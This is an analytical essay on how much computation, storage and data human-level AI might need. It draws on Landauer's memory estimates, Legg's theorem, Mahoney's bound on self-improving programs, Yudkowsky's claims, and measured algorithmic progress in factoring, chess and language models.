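Even if the brain's program is short, running it may take a large machine. Kurzweil's own example, the Mandelbrot set, shows that a short formula can require a lot of computation. This endlessly detailed figure comes from a formula of about six characters, which a computer applies repeatedly to each point in the picture. An image of a million points, with up to a thousand repetitions for each, can take a billion steps.

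Genes have a similar relationship to the brain. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome as specifying a process that builds a brain able to learn. The genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and the resulting brain has 86 billion neurons. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so natural selection should have favoured a smaller one if the same abilities had been easy to achieve with far fewer neurons. This is evidence against an easy way to reduce the number of neurons, but not against one that requires a complete redesign. As Yudkowsky pointed out, an engineer can make several changes together when each would be harmful alone, but evolution can't.

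Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives another reason to doubt that better algorithms will make hardware unimportant. If a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking were of little value, the brain should shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. He concluded that some improvements in their algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. Better software may let a small machine match a person, and may also increase the advantage of having a large one.

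The inherited program also needs years of experience before it produces a capable adult. Mahoney ended his 2006 post by saying that AI must include machine learning and a rich source of data. He has kept to this view. In *The Future of AI* (2025), he recalls his estimate that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, mostly for collecting what people know.

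## Knowledge and data as the limit

If knowledge is what AI lacks, as Mahoney believed, the size of the machine it needs depends partly on how much an adult knows. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated that amount in the 1980s.

### Two bits per second

Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, which had close ties to Bell Labs. Claude Shannon had founded information theory at Bell Labs to work out how much information a telephone line can carry. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured what went in and what came out.

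Landauer (1986), in *How Much do People Remember?*, analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took a test, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory could raise their scores. Because people can also guess some answers correctly, researchers often tested a second group who had never seen or heard the material, and took the difference between the two groups' scores as the amount remembered. Landauer converted this difference into bits and divided it by the time people had spent memorising.

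*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one way Landauer converted people's accuracy at recognising pictures into bits. The method assumes that the brain gives every picture a random code of a fixed length. If the codes are short, a new picture will often have the same code as an old one, and the person will wrongly recognise it. With 13-bit codes there are 8,192 possibilities, so someone who has studied 1,000 pictures would wrongly recognise about 11% of new ones. Landauer arrived at 10 to 14 bits per picture.

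People remembered close to 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Someone who kept this up for 16 hours a day over 70 years would store

2 bits per second × 1.5 × 10^9 seconds = 3 × 10^9 bits,

or about 370 megabytes. The usual round figure is 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, and Merkle thought it was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle and the working memory that holds a few things in mind at once. When Robert Bradbury quoted it on the Extropians list in October 2001, he warned that recalling something may differ from recognising it. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticised the estimate in the journal that had published the original paper, and Landauer titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A brain might need far more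 storage to acquire 10^9 bits of memories than to hold them.

Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for language alone. They concluded that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits, which would roughly fill a floppy disk. Nearly all of this is word meanings, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, and grammar takes fewer than 700.

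Other people started from the brain's parts and got much larger numbers. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives 10 to 100 terabytes, assuming about a byte per synapse, as Moravec did. Von Neumann had earlier based his estimate on all the nerve impulses in a lifetime.

| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's own language | 10^7 |
| What people demonstrably remember | 10^9 |
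| One byte for each synapse | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Every nerve impulse in a lifetime | 10^20 |

Only the first two rows measure knowledge. The others measure machinery or traffic, so they are irrelevant to what a machine would have to be told.

### A PC that lacked only a childhood

Mahoney used Landauer's figure in the October 2006 post where he limited the brain's program to the length of its DNA. The *Skeptic* article had allowed thousands or millions of bits per synapse. Mahoney replied that a synapse holds about one bit in the Hopfield model, a simple mathematical model of how connected neurons store patterns. He thought the real average was lower because the brain keeps spare copies in case of errors, and many neurons do fixed jobs, such as passing on signals, and learn nothing.

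He also compared Landauer's figure with how much a person might read in a lifetime. Shannon had estimated that a character of English carries about one bit of information, since a reader can guess many letters from the ones before. A billion characters therefore carry about 10^9 bits. Reading them at 250 words per minute takes half an hour a day for 60 years, which is a believable amount for a lifetime. But nobody remembers every word, so the agreement with Landauer is partly luck.

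In July 2007, in his exchange with Grimes on the "singularity" list, Mahoney concluded that if Turing and Landauer were right, a PC already had enough computational power to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. Mahoney wrote that the PC lacked training data, which could come only from the experience of growing up in a human body. Grimes agreed with this, though he disagreed with Mahoney about much else.

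The argument has a gap because both figures Mahoney cited are for storage, which doesn't determine how many operations per second a conversation takes. A 2007 PC could hold everything Landauer thought a person remembers, but it might have been too slow to use it.

Within a year Mahoney had raised the storage figure a thousandfold. He worked on text compression, which is closely related to prediction because a program that guesses the next character well needs few bits to record the actual one. In April 2008 he wrote on the "agi" list that modelling a gigabyte of text, about a lifetime's worth, seemed to take considerably more than a few gigabytes of memory. He now guessed that language alone, without any connection to the senses, would need at least 10^13 operations per second and 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) of memory, which was more than any ordinary PC had in 2008.

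Steve Richfield, whom he was answering, called the comparison with Landauer "apples and oranges". Landauer had counted finished memories, while Mahoney was counting the workspace a learner needs to decide what to remember. Byrnes came to a similar view in a 2024 addition to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A learner may have to track an enormous number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. After learning, it can discard the rest. This would explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

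Byrnes first estimated that the finished memories would take up 10 gigabytes, which would mean storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, fifty times Landauer's rate. He thought this was, if anything, too high, but later raised it. On any of these figures, a finished mind needs far fewer bits of storage than a brain has synapses, but learning may require a machine with far more storage than the finished mind needs.

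### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that there is a limit to how far a small program could make up for a lack of knowledge by being extremely good at learning.

Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. K stands for a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes it out. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next digit. It can learn to predict the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem concerns a predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity n or less:

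K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. In other words, a predictor able to learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

The proof sets a trap for the predictor:

1. Take any predictor p and ask it for the first digit. Write down the opposite.
2. Show p the digits so far, ask for the next one, and again write down the opposite. Continue for ever.
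3. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
4. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to reverse its answers. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c.
5. If p can learn everything up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n. So K(p) + c > n.

The limit is almost exact, because Legg described a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns every sequence up to complexity n. It runs all programs of n bits or fewer side by side and copies one that has matched the digits so far. When n is 1,000, there are about 2^1001 such programs, so no computer could ever use this method.

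The theorem sets a minimum length for the program but doesn't limit the hardware, since it allows the predictor unlimited time, storage and data. A program as long as Landauer's estimate would meet that minimum for sequences of up to about 10^9 bits and still fit on a compact disc.

The theorem also allows a simple program to learn some complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in nothing but zeros, however complicated its opening. One that looks for repetition can learn a random string of a million digits that repeats forever. The theorem applies only to predictors that succeed with every sequence up to a certain complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. Natural data isn't designed to defeat a particular program, although a human opponent might produce data that is. The same limit applies to people, who still manage well enough.

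So Legg ruled out a one-page program that can learn everything, but not a short one that can learn most of what matters in this world. Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, cited the theorem when he asked whether a simple program could make up for a lack of knowledge with brute force. He suspected that a self-improving program would need at least a description of the hardware or programming language it runs on and a model of its environment, though he did not know how complex that model would have to be.

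### What a program can gain by rewriting itself

If a seed AI could get extra knowledge from its own thinking alone, a small program on one computer could become very capable without anyone collecting data. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to SL4 in June, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of this kind of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He excluded programs that make random changes and let an outside test choose the best, and programs that are told how to improve. In September he announced his own self-improving program, which he called rather trivial, with a draft paper on what it could and couldn't achieve.

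*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises Mahoney's paper. A goal is a rule that gives each possible output a score. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher given the same running time. A self-improving program P1 writes a better program, P2, which writes a better P3, and so on. Mahoney proved that the gain in Kolmogorov complexity after n steps grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

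The reason is simple. To reproduce the nth program, one needs only the first program and the number n. Run P1, run whatever it writes, and stop after n steps. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P1) + log₂ n + a small overhead.

A million rewrites can add about 20 bits of information, and a billion about 30. By this measure, a program learns almost nothing by rewriting itself without outside data.

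Some people on SL4 had started from a stronger premise, that a machine can never produce a more complex machine. Peter de Blanc pointed out that this is false. His counterexample is a machine that makes copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. There are infinitely many such machines but only finitely many short programs, so eventually a copy must be more complex than the original. The extra complexity comes only from the longer model number, so it isn't useful, and it stays within Mahoney's bound.

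Yudkowsky answered that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong thing to measure. *Complexity and Intelligence* warned that the word "complexity" suggests a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears, which is not what the mathematical quantity measures. The rules of chess fit on a page. A short program could in principle use them to work out the best move in every possible position, so the full list of best moves has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the rules. But someone with the list could beat any player alive, which the rules alone would not make possible.

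A later online discussion, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, makes the same point about speed. A general-purpose program of fixed complexity can simulate any other program, even a much cleverer one, if given that program as data. The simulation may be hopelessly slow, but a self-improving program could find a much faster program that does the same job. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a practical example. In 2017 it started with the rules of chess and no human games, played against itself, and became stronger than the best existing chess program.

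This reply works for chess, because the rules contain everything there is to know about the game. But a program can't work out the boiling point of water or the name of someone's sister by thinking alone, however fast it runs. Mahoney's bound therefore matters for knowledge of the world but hardly affects skill in mathematics or games. It stops applying once the program has a camera, a laboratory or an Internet connection.

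The reply is a problem for anyone who wants a small machine, because a program that rewrites itself to run faster may have to grow. Looking up the best chess move in a list of every position is faster than working it out from the rules, but the list would need far more storage than anyone could build.

Self-improvement can also stop for more ordinary reasons. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it can't get any faster.

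### Is there a ceiling?

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist after whom the Hutter Prize is named, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether intelligence has an upper bound. On the measure he and Legg had proposed, it does. They defined a mind's intelligence as its average success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^−K(environment) × average reward in that environment.

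If rewards run from 0 to 1, the total cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. A machine could then be a thousand times as intelligent as a person only if a person scored below 0.001. Nobody knows what a person would score, since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the best possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones, and takes the action with the best expected result. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, calls it the theoretical limit of superintelligence. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

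Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near human level, at least if one counts large groups of AIs. Hutter also considered a world of digital minds that keep speeding up. The only change they noticed might be that everything outside was slowing down. They would be faster but not necessarily cleverer, like the AI that Kuipers imagined leaving alone for a weekend.

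Computational complexity theory, which describes how fast the work grows as problems get bigger, suggests another possible limit. The writer Ramez Naam used it to argue against a runaway intelligence explosion. Suppose a designer of intelligence 1 can create an AI of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI of intelligence x can then create one of intelligence 2√x, so successive generations reach 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and never exceed 4.

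In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects to nearly every step in arguments of this kind. Complexity theory usually deals with perfect answers to the worst case, while people mostly want a good answer to an ordinary case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 one had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two machines can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude even if their running times grow at the same steep rate.

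Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computation, and Gwern points out that a capable AI could get more. If an AI with k times the hardware can do k times the design work, the ceiling in Naam's model rises from 4 to 4k, so a thousand times the hardware would raise it to 4,000. Gwern's reply is a good defence of the idea that machines can greatly surpass people, but this part supports those who expected such machines to be large.

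### A few insights or a great deal of content

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what an intelligent machine would mostly consist of. Yudkowsky expected it to be built on a few deep insights about how to think. He thought a program with those insights could learn the rest quickly, and whoever found them first might gain a large lead. Hanson thought a capable mind depends mainly on a vast collection of particular knowledge and skills, which many people would have to build up gradually.

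Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, a program that searched for rules of thumb. Hanson concluded from Lenat's career that researchers overrate the design of the program, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He thought that once a system had enough, it could learn more by reading and asking questions.

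Yudkowsky argued that Cyc knew very little. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but Cyc would be left with labels that had no connection to dogs or rain, because that connection had existed only in the minds of the people reading the words.

One commenter supported Yudkowsky by arguing that people acquire information far faster than evolution does, and that evolution produces flawed designs, such as the backward wiring of the retina, so a much faster learner than a person may be possible. The commenter also asked whether a growing baby really gets raw data. The question is fair because parents choose much of what a baby hears and simplify it.

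Systems built since then partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Nobody achieved fluent conversation by typing in facts, so Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. But the learning programs that succeeded are short, and nearly all the knowledge in the resulting systems came from enormous amounts of text, which looks more like Hanson's picture.

Earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky had argued in his story "That Alien Message" that a reasoner can learn a great deal from very little data. In the story, a civilisation of extremely clever people receives a trickle of pictures from another universe, whose inhabitants think far more slowly, and works out much of that universe's physics from these few pictures. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

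Three ordinary webcam frames contain about 22 million bits, and the equations of general relativity take up perhaps a few thousand, so the number of bits is not the limit. But at the Earth's surface, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by about one part in a billion. That difference is much smaller than the width of a pixel, so the frames could not show which theory was right. Yudkowsky claimed only that Einstein's theory would be among the hypotheses considered.

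Getting it on the list takes computation. A reasoner that tried every program up to 300 bits long would have about 4 × 10^90 to check. Lloyd's one-kilogram ultimate laptop, running since the Big Bang, would have performed about 2 × 10^68 operations. A real mind would need a far better method than trying everything, and the story doesn't describe one. According to Genewein and colleagues, no computer can run the reasoner that makes the fewest mistakes on average for the data it has seen. Learning from less data tends to take more computing, which makes it harder on a small machine.

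### A human mind on a chip from 1982

Yudkowsky made his most extreme claim about hardware in 2021, when he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that the mind might have poorer fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". Byrnes quotes the remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and says he found no written justification for it.

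A 286 can address 16 megabytes of memory, which is

16 × 1,048,576 × 8 = 1.3 × 10^8 bits.

Byrnes pointed out that the chip can't hold more than 16 megabytes of information, about an eighth of Landauer's estimate, however intelligent it is. He suspected that the world is too complicated for anyone to get by on so little knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work things out from scratch whenever it needs them.

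The other objection is speed. One critic considered a machine that has to catch a ball thrown from a few metres away, using three small black-and-white images of 320 by 240 pixels. A very simple image filter takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. A 286 processor running at 12.5 million cycles per second takes 13 cycles for a multiplication and 7 for an addition, so it needs 14.4 microseconds per pixel and 1.1 seconds per image. It would finish the third image after 3.3 seconds, long after the ball had landed.

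An engineer who had written vision programs replied that nobody would do it that way. The machine could look at one point in sixteen, find the thrower, and then process only the small area around the ball. Human eyes work similarly, with sharp vision only in a small patch at the centre. Looking at one point in sixteen would cut the time for an image to about 0.07 seconds, and the critic conceded.

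But catching a ball is only one of the things a person does, usually while doing others. A 286 performs about 1.8 million additions per second, at 7 cycles each. Moravec's estimate for the brain is more than fifty million times that. Shortcuts reduced the computation needed to catch a ball by a factor of sixteen, but nobody has shown that the computation needed for thinking in general can be reduced by a factor of fifty million.

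The memory objection is easier to answer, because a 286 can also read from a hard disk. Landauer's 125 megabytes would have fitted on a large disk of the late 1980s. Byrnes himself gives a reason to think this could work. A person may look at a painting and not notice that it resembles a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain checked everything it knew several times a second, no one would need such a reminder. Most of what a person knows must therefore be idle at any given moment, so it could be kept on a disk. By Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, everything a person knows about language would fit in the chip's main memory ten times over.

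Disks of that period took about 20 to 40 milliseconds to find an item, which allows 25 to 50 lookups per second. That might be enough for remembering a name, but it would be a serious handicap for any thought that draws on hundreds of facts at once. The answer also depends on Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers. If a person needs the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes now allows, no disk of the 1980s would have come close to holding it.

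Even if Yudkowsky is right about the 286, that would not help a lone programmer. He imagined a superintelligence writing the program, and it would presumably use an enormous amount of computing to make the program that compact.

### What models store and what they read

Language models are programs that learn to predict text. They store knowledge in their parameters, the adjustable numbers of a neural network, and researchers can measure how much they store. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, counted the facts the models could reproduce, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues used random strings, which contain no patterns and can only be memorised, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

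At these rates, Landauer's 10^9 bits would take between 280 and 500 million parameters. At one byte per parameter, they would fill at most 500 megabytes, which any modern phone can hold. A network that filled the whole memory of a 286 would have about 17 million parameters and could store only 3% to 6% of Landauer's figure. So if Landauer was right, a small machine can now store what a person knows, though one in 1982 could not.

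Language models acquire their knowledge from far more text than a person encounters. Genewein and colleagues mention carefully filtered collections of three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 2.2 trillion English words, which would take a person reading day and night at 250 words per minute about 17,000 years. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so a model trained on such a collection reads over 20,000 times as much as the child.

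The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model also learns many languages, several sciences and many facts about celebrities that no thirteen-year-old knows. Children also get information from sources other than words. If each eye sends a million points ten times a second, as in Moravec's calculation, and each point carries one bit, a child's eyes deliver about 5 × 10^15 bits in thirteen years, around fifty times as much raw data as the text. But most of it is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without any of it, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

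Some of the gap comes from how people train models. In the first BabyLM contest in 2023, the best entries learned from no more than 100 million words but scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. They knew far fewer facts. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that a child learns nearly 2,000 bits about language every day for 18 years. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, that would take about a quarter of an hour a day.

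Mahoney expected the missing data to come only from growing up in a human body. He was right that data was missing, but models learned to converse from human writing instead. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They suggest that AIs could produce more data themselves through simulations, searches for better answers and interaction with the world.

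A machine that learned as efficiently as a child would matter more to the question of size. Byrnes calculates that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for language models could be several hundred million. If a learning method matched the child's ratio and one gaming PC could run the finished mind, similar PCs could also train it.

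## How far better algorithms have replaced hardware

Programmers have often made a problem thousands of times easier without changing the hardware, which encouraged people who expected small thinking machines. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) quotes an example that Yudkowsky used in 2007, worked out by Geordie Rose, the chief technology officer of the quantum-computing company D-Wave. Rose calculated how long it would take to factor a 75-digit number, which means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Blue Gene/L, an IBM supercomputer of 2007, would take ten years with an algorithm from 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would take three years with an algorithm from 2007. Yudkowsky said that for anything except a very easy AI problem, he would much rather have modern theory and an Apple II than 1970s theory and a Blue Gene.

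### Checking the factoring example

The Apple II's three years are easy to reproduce. The quadratic sieve, a factoring method from the early 1980s, takes roughly exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps to factor a number n. For a 75-digit number, ln n is about 172.7 and ln ln n about 5.15, so the sum is

e^√(172.7 × 5.15) = e^29.83 = 9 × 10^12 steps.

The Apple II's processor ran at about a million cycles per second. If each step takes ten cycles, the machine performs 10^5 steps per second and finishes in 9 × 10^7 seconds, or just under three years. This is optimistic, because the formula ignores constant factors and an 8-bit processor needs many cycles to handle long numbers. Memory would also be a problem, because the method collects several thousand partial results and then combines them in a large table. With 5,000 partial results, a full table has 25 million entries and takes up 3 megabytes at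 one bit per entry. The Apple II had at most 48 kilobytes of memory, so the table would have had to be stored on floppy disks, and swapping them would have added a good deal of time.

The supercomputer's ten years are harder to explain. Yudkowsky's remark doesn't name the 1977 algorithm, and Rose's own calculation has not been found. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* lists the continued fraction method under 1975, so it was available by 1977. That method takes about exp(√(2 × ln n × ln ln n)) steps, which is 2 × 10^18 for a 75-digit number. According to *IBM's Blue Gene Pulls Away from the Pack* (2007), Blue Gene/L could sustain 478 trillion calculations per second after its expansion that summer. It would have finished in 73 minutes at one calculation per step, or in five days at a hundred. To take ten years, each step would have to use about 70,000 calculations.

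A weaker method, Pollard's rho, also from 1975, comes closer to Rose's figure. It needs about 6 × 10^18 steps to factor the hardest 75-digit numbers, and a hundred processors make it only ten times faster. At a hundred calculations per step, Blue Gene/L's 212,992 processors would have taken about 17 years. Rose may have had this method in mind, but that is a guess.

If the continued fraction method is the right comparison, Yudkowsky's conclusion is backwards for this problem. The newer algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 230,000, but the supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, was nearly five billion times faster than the Apple II and would have finished within the week.

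The advantage of the newer algorithm also depends on the size of the number:

| Digits | Steps, continued fractions | Steps, quadratic sieve | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^6 | 560 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^10 | 16,000 |
| 75 | 2 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^12 | 230,000 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^15 | 2,300,000 |

How much faster the 2007 algorithm is depends on the difficulty of the problem. It is hundreds of times faster on an easy problem and millions of times faster on a hard one.

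### Is thinking like factoring?

Factoring is unusually well suited to this kind of progress. The problem is exactly defined, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* adds that people were probably trying to factor longer numbers, so the record reflects deliberate effort. There was also a lot of room for improvement. Lehigh's chronology describes hard 27-digit numbers as intractable in 1967. By 1983 a team at Sandia National Laboratories had factored a 69-digit number on a Cray 1 supercomputer.

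Better algorithms have helped much less with other problems, such as sorting a list into order. Merge sort dates from 1945, and mathematicians have proved that no sorting method based on comparing items can beat it by more than a constant factor on long lists. Someone who looked at sorting instead of factoring would conclude that a new computer helps far more than a new algorithm.

Nobody knows whether thinking is more like factoring or more like sorting. Thinking has no exact definition and probably consists of many different problems. Factoring shows that a method can remain far from the best possible for decades while experts work on it, so the inefficiency of current AI programs would not be obvious to the people who write them.

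### Planning, chess and other measured cases

The mathematician Martin Grötschel gave another popular example, which *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) takes from a report to the US president. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Like factoring, the problem is exactly defined, and companies would pay for a faster solution.

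Katja Grace tried to get a more representative picture in her 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. She collected decades of results on problems such as chess, Go, factoring, physics simulation and logical puzzles. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, a finding Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown quote in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The comparison is in doublings, so if hardware became 1,024 times faster (ten doublings), algorithms added a further factor of 32 to 1,024 (five to ten doublings). The algorithmic gains usually came in small steps, and progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years.

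Grace thought even these figures were optimistic, because people notice the problems on which progress is fast, and such problems tend to have good measures. Researchers may also want their own field to look successful. Her findings support the view that algorithms matter about as much as hardware, but they fall far short of justifying Yudkowsky's preference for the Apple II.

Chess allows a direct comparison with a human mind. *Intelligence explosion analysis draft* compares Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 running at about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, with Deep Junior, which drew a match with him in 2003. The draft claimed a hundredfold improvement in six years but gave Deep Junior's speed as 0.15 trillion, which a reader pointed out was only a tenfold difference. The published version corrected the speed to 0.015 trillion, which does give a hundredfold difference. Deep Blue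 did most of its work on special chess chips, so its speed in ordinary instructions is only a rough conversion.

In 2020 Michael Hippke measured how the playing strength of Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, fell as he gave it less computation. He matched the results to the speeds of old machines and concluded that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994. Such a PC ran at perhaps 70 million instructions per second, about a 20,000th of Deep Blue's speed. But the PC chess programs of the 1990s already used their hardware much better than Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the gain over those programs at about a hundredfold, or ten years of hardware progress. He also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow hardware than conventional programs do.

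The supporters of small machines were right about chess. A computer on sale in 1994 could have matched the world champion if somebody had known how to program it, so there was a real hardware overhang. It is harder to argue that a machine could play a thousand times better. *The Curve of Capability* describes a rule that each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points. At 60 points per doubling, a thousandfold increase adds about 600 points, and the faster machine would score about 97% against the slower one. That is an overwhelming advantage at chess, but it would be hard to call it a thousandfold advantage in skill.

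### How fast language models have become cheaper

Neural networks provide the most relevant record today. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition network to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Chips that double in speed every two years would have become 11 times faster in that time.

The standard estimate for language models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues there used several hundred models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how performance depends on training compute and on the model's date. When a later model performed better than its training compute could explain, they counted the difference as evidence of better algorithms. They concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given performance had fallen about threefold every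 year, or about 22,000-fold in total.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this estimate with two other well-known ones, all with halving times between six and eight months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because they don't measure the same thing. Epoch's figure is for training compute, another comes from the falling price of running freely available models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

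Newer estimates vary much more. Ho returned to the subject in February 2026 with Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He now puts the gain at tenfold a year across every stage of training, not only the initial stage of learning to predict text, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far, and gets 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This is the rate for developers who are catching up, who can copy published methods or train on the output of stronger models. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size that learn from a fixed amount of data.

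If these rates continued, a thousandfold gain would take very different lengths of time:

| What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training, at fixed model size and data | 1.6 | 15 |
| Initial training only, 2012–2023 | 3 | 6 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 | 3 |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

Nearly all of these figures are for training, but the size of the machine that a finished mind needs depends on the compute required to run it. Training and running efficiency often improve together, but not always. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering improves them as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would, but these models also take substantially more compute to run.

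### Gains that appear only on large machines

A supporter of small machines would probably take "22,000 times more efficient" to mean that one home computer in 2023 could do what took 22,000 such computers in 2012. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing algorithmic improvements from small models and retraining them.

The researchers started from a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the pre-Transformer design, but combining the improvements in one model produced only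 a 7.9-fold gain, evidently because some of them fixed the same problem.

Several improvements were too difficult to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They allowed a factor of 2 for models that use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The total for a small model is

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 76.

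This leaves a factor of about 290 between the measured gain and Epoch's 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by looking at how the improvements depend on scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the older type of network that processes text strictly in order. The LSTMs fell further behind as the performance target rose, needing 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformers at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. The same trend gives a factor of 77 at 2017 training budgets. The gains from the other component changes they tested did not grow in this way.

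Another gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide computation between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the network. In 2022 a DeepMind group showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The two methods give nearly the same result for a small model, but the older one wastes much of the computation for a large model.

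Extended to the largest training budgets of 2023, the calculation looks like this:

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

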